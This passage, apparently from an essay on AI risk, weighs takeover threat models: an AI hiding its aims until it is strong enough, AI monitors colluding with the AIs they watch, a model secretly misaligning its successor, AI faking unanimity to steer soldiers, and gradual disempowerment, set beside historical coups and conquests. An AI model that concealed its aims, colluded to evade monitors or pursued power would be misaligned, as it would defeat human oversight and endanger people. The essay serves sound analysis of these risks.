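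An appendix to the book answers that slow growth would not help. If people tried to enslave young dragons, the dragons would wait until they were all mature, however long that took, and then burn their captors. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons would behave, since there are none, whereas developers have a record with AI. Models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed what went wrong and patched it.

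The dragons can wait because nobody replaces them. Developers replace their leading models often, and a new model may not share the old one's aims, so an AI that waits may lose its chance. It could avoid this by passing its aims on. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, one model secretly makes its successor even less aligned with the developers' wishes than it is itself.

A patient AI also has to judge correctly when it is strong enough. Human plotters have good reasons to wait for favourable odds, but about half of recorded coup attempts fail. An AI that judged its chances no better would fail about half the time, and each failure would warn people. If it waited for a 95% chance of success and estimated that chance accurately, it would fail only one time in twenty.

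The Microsoft example is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Companies and governments depend on Microsoft's software, so it would be very hard for them to remove. An AI in the same position would resemble the adviser that equips the world with robots, and every year in the middle range would make it harder to get rid of. Patching is also limited, because it corrects only the faults people notice. Users complain when a chatbot ignores their instructions, but they would have no reason to complain about one that followed every instruction while waiting for a chance to take over.

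Barak expects warning signs because he thinks current models show what he calls bounded misalignment, a claim that can be checked. In his view, they cheat, cut corners or break common-sense rules in ways related to their assigned task, but they don't pretend to work on one thing while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of their own. If that is right, developers can use AIs to watch other AIs, because the monitors won't collude with the AIs they watch. If each of five monitors independently had an even chance of catching a hidden plan, at least one would catch it about 97% of the time. If all five colluded with the AI they watched, none would report it.

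Barak grants that scheming could emerge as models improve and that testing for it will get harder. Some people believe that current models already scheme and hide it well. Barak recommends monitoring throughout training, to catch scheming while a model is still bad at it. He works for a company that sells these models, so he has some interest in the answer, as do Barnett and his colleagues.

The 2026 cases that Axios described, in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously, are evidence against the view that a badly behaved AI would always hide until it could win. These agents acted when they had no prospect of taking over, and people found out. The cases also cast some doubt on the idea that misbehaviour stays bounded. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that only impatient agents get caught, so we can't learn anything about patient ones from the known cases. This is possible, but only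 if the same models produce both reckless agents and perfectly disciplined ones.

Whether such warnings make anyone safer depends on the response. Barak notes that governments reacted quickly to covid and slowly to climate change, and he fears AI may be more like climate, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". Barnett and colleagues' comparison with cars assumes that somebody fixes the fault. That is usually true within one company, but it is less certain when armies and rival companies are afraid to switch off the faulty system.

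### Coups

Coups are the best-documented attempts to seize power with existing means. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a worldwide list of coups, define one as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The working paper *coups and regimes*, which draws on their research, gives 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded.

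The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which runs the largest such registry, lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempted ones and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. If "attempted" means that the plotters tried and failed, coups succeeded 54% of the time. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the figure to 41%.

A small group with soldiers and a radio station can thus take over a country in days, and about half of such attempts succeed. These figures overstate how easy this is, because people mostly try when they expect to win, and many abandoned plots are missing from lists of coup attempts. Unlike an AI, plotters also already hold positions in the army or the state, by Powell and Thyne's definition, so some people are used to obeying them.

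A coup also wins control of only one country. If an AI had to take each of the nine nuclear-armed states separately, with an independent, even chance each time, it would take all nine about once in 512 tries. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent. An AI that controlled one country could use its money and army against the next, but a failed attempt would put the other states on guard.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, explains how a small part of an army can seize power. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers care above all about ending up on the winning side, because nobody wants a bloodbath. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, and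 the lack of open opposition seems to confirm it. Sometimes they call the generals together and declare that everyone present has agreed, and nobody objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know how many others feel the same.

An AI that controlled what officers saw on their screens could use this mechanism, creating the false impression of unanimity more easily than plotters who have to storm a building. But soldiers must also find the new ruler believable, and few would expect their comrades to accept orders from a machine. An AI would probably need a human to make the announcement, and that person could later turn against it.

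Coups can also be reversed. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back. The officers needed other people to keep the country working. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would weaken this check, because a ruler could use it to replace people who refused to cooperate. So an AI or a junta could seize power long before it stopped needing the people it ruled, and until then its position would not be secure.

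### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquerors have also taken foreign territory with far fewer people than they faced. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses three cases from the early 1500s to argue that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more strength than the rest of the world combined, to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán. He defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and recruited its survivors. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague, and captured the emperor at a meeting after promising peace. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized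 the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against enemies who sometimes had more guns than he did.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to a modest lead in technology and to skill at strategy and diplomacy learned from earlier conquests. Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle and defeated rivals can become allies too. By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without, in which the winning side's advisers have become its real rulers by the end.

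Readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquerors won. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed a large majority of the native population, including the Inca emperor and his successor. Europeans couldn't conquer Africa, whose people had immunity, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that losing nine-tenths of its people would reduce an empire's strength only about tenfold, while the conquerors were outnumbered by thousands to one. His critics think a society that loses so many people may stop working altogether. Kokotajlo for a time limited his conclusion to periods of chaos, but he dropped the limit after reading three history books.

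The objection matters for AI because smallpox played the same role for Cortés as the virus does for Sable, and Cortés didn't have to design it. Afonso's case avoids this problem, but he took ports and left the empires around them standing. Kokotajlo's essay also began with two spectacular victories, and he then looked for a third. When asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. Japan in the 1850s also faced foreigners with much better ships and guns, but it kept its independence by modernising.

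The most useful episode for the argument about warning is Cortés's defeat at Tenochtitlán in July 1520, when the city's people besieged him and he fought his way out with heavy losses. The Aztecs then knew what he wanted and had ten months to prepare, with at least as many warriors as he would bring back. They still lost, because smallpox struck them and neighbouring cities that resented their rule joined the attack. They had a clear warning but couldn't unite the region behind them. Barnett and colleagues expect people to observe problems and correct their course, whereas the adviser scenario assumes that competing companies and countries can't.

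History gives much less reason to expect that anyone could rule the whole world, since no empire has ever done it. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk noted that the largest premodern empires reached about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who ruled about 110 million, split in a war of succession within a generation. Native rebellions in Mexico continued until 1933. Kokotajlo attributes these limits to distance, language and the difficulty of keeping a ruling group loyal to itself.

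Several of these limits might not apply to AIs, whose copies could communicate instantly and would have no heirs to fight over power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways in which advanced AI could make power permanent. A regime could fix the values of its AI supporters, whereas its human supporters might not stay loyal. AI could also allow commitments that nobody can revoke, and surveillance good enough to find opponents early, though the same surveillance would help a government find people plotting a coup. All of this requires AIs that keep the same values over long periods and across many copies. Developers can't ensure that if they can't yet guarantee a model's aims, and a hostile AI might have the same trouble with its own successors.

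### Coups with loyal machines

Davidson is mainly concerned that people will use AI to seize power themselves. With Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, he wrote a 2025 report on how a small group could do this. In the AXRP interview he distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the limits on the office one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well and executive coups less well.

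His best example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. *Coups and regimes* lists 13 coup attempts there since 1950, all of which failed, whereas the gradual takeover succeeded.

Davidson thinks AI would help such a leader in two ways. Powerful AI would be a great advantage in a long political struggle if opponents had nothing comparable. It could also replace the officials and soldiers whose consent the leader now needs. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their comrades to be too, but Davidson says it might currently be legal to build military robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief. It would be enough for a tenth of the robots to secretly obey the plotters if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

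Barak has the same worry about civilian government, where AI tax inspectors wouldn't leak documents or resign if a president ordered them to target his opponents. He doesn't want to rely on AIs of good character to refuse, partly because an AI inside a secret facility can't know whether its task is part of a power grab. He would give courts, legislatures and the press strong AI of their own so they could check the executive. He also thinks some defences against rogue AI would make a human power grab easier. Restricting the best models to a few trusted organisations may keep them from terrorists, but it creates the exclusive access that Davidson fears.

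A human dictatorship could make an AI takeover easier, though it is not one itself, because people remain in charge. If an army obeys one person, an AI has only that person to deceive. A dictator who has dismissed his officials also has nobody left to tell him what the machines are doing.

### Losing control with no decisive moment

Some people wanted the change in Venezuela, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control in which no AI seeks power and no sudden jump in ability occurs. They think economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. This dependence protects people even when nobody intends it.

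Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money, and customers have money because somebody pays for their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, most income will no longer go to workers, and businesses will gradually stop producing mainly for them. States would need their citizens less too, as Binder also argues.

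Firms that kept people involved in every decision would lose to firms that didn't, and people would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take. Companies could then spend their growing profits on politics and public opinion, which would weaken the laws meant to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect this feedback to defeat attempts to use one system to protect another.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich in absolute terms, through share ownership or public payments, while their influence over what the economy does shrinks towards nothing. In the harsher one, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. They think the loss could be "effectively irreversible", because a state that ran on machines would not depend on people as past regimes did. Even regimes that committed atrocities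 left people some influence, and they eventually fell if they failed to meet basic needs.

This account doesn't involve molecular machines, but it does require AI and robots to become better than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), a critique, points out that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped at systems that could do most office work but couldn't maintain a power line, people would keep a good deal of their bargaining power. The claim that nobody could reverse the process is also less certain than the claim that it would start. Barak thinks an underclass couldn't be permanent in a democracy, since dislike of AI already unites American voters of both parties and few politicians in either party really believe in leaving everything to the market. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the process also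 erodes voters' power. Much depends on whether voters act while governments still need their work and taxes.

The usual safety measures fit this problem badly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers are under competitive pressure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise concludes that no single system or event causes the loss, so people would have to deal with much of it downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

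Barak guesses that if things went wrong, the result would be a "hot mess" with no single cause. He compares it with the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his sketch, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist attack frightens Washington into keeping the best models for laboratories and the military. China begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes its AI and robots have given it a temporary lead, and it strikes first. This war could happen without new kinds of weapons or an AI that aims to start it.

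### Five routes to extinction

Most of these paths end with people alive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible extinction events by who intends the killing. It counts events that kill all or almost all humans, a looser standard than RAND's, which required everyone to die. The five categories cover every case, and they don't overlap because an event that fits several goes into the first that applies.

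| Who intends to kill | Example scenario | How people die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as workers, buyers and voters | Solar panels and machines take over the farmland, and most people starve |
| States | Armies of drones attack automatically when a rival crosses a fixed line | Each response triggers another, until the war is global |
| Institutions | Robotics companies that can mine and manufacture for themselves fight their own governments | One company releases pathogens, having vaccinated its staff |
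| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse in a realistic simulated world | A coordinated attack around the world |
| AI | An AI that runs social media bribes an employee for a copy of a more general AI, and the two take over the internet and many robots | Their human supporters win a war, and the AIs later use the remaining people as raw material |

The classification is sound almost by definition, because somebody either intends the killing or doesn't. The examples have no probabilities attached, and some rest on doubtful steps. In the first, humanoid robots start to become common in 2027 and make up perhaps 2% of the figures on big-city streets. In a city of ten million, that would be about 200,000 robots, more than makers are likely to have shipped worldwide by the end of 2026.

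The terrorists' scenario depends on an invention, a simulator, although it appears to use ordinary means. A plan with many steps normally fails somewhere, and Critch and Tsimerman suppose that enough practice in simulation removes the faults. The simulator would have to predict how governments and crowds react to events that have never happened. The first-attempt objection to molecular machines applies to the simulator almost unchanged.

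In the examples where nobody does the killing, or institutions do, machines learn to run an economy without people before the deaths begin. In the example where AIs do the killing, much of humanity dies earlier, in the war over who will rule, but the AIs exterminate the survivors only after their robots can run an economy alone. This order fits RAND's finding that existing means could hardly kill everyone directly, and the Observatory's reply that control could come first. The last example also follows Kokotajlo's pattern closely, because the AIs announce themselves before they have won and a large minority of people joins them to be on the side of a rising power.

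### Which conclusions need a new technology

Some common conclusions about AI risk depend on molecular machines or on a weapon designed entirely on a computer. Others depend only on better robots and software, which count here as extensions of existing means even though some are still years away.

| Conclusion | Needs a new technology? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at once | Yes, as far as anyone has shown | RAND's team found no existing weapon that reaches everybody, and survivors of a designed disease would still have to be hunted down |
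| There is no warning | Not strictly | An AI could hide its aims until capable robots were everywhere, but developers, rivals and other AIs would all have to miss the signs for years |
| People get only one try | Yes, while machines still need human workers | A failed attempt with existing means leaves people able to respond, though a later attempt may be final |
| A small group seizes a country with AI | No | Plotters already succeed in about half of recorded coups, and loyal machines would reduce the number of people they need |
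| Humans lose control over years | No | Kulveit and colleagues need only AI that keeps improving and competition that rewards its use |
| Nobody can reverse the loss | No, but it needs nearly full automation | Rulers who depend on their subjects can still lose power, as Ghana's officers did |
| Catastrophe without takeover | No | Automated escalation between states, or an AI with only a major strategic advantage, could kill millions and leave nobody in control |
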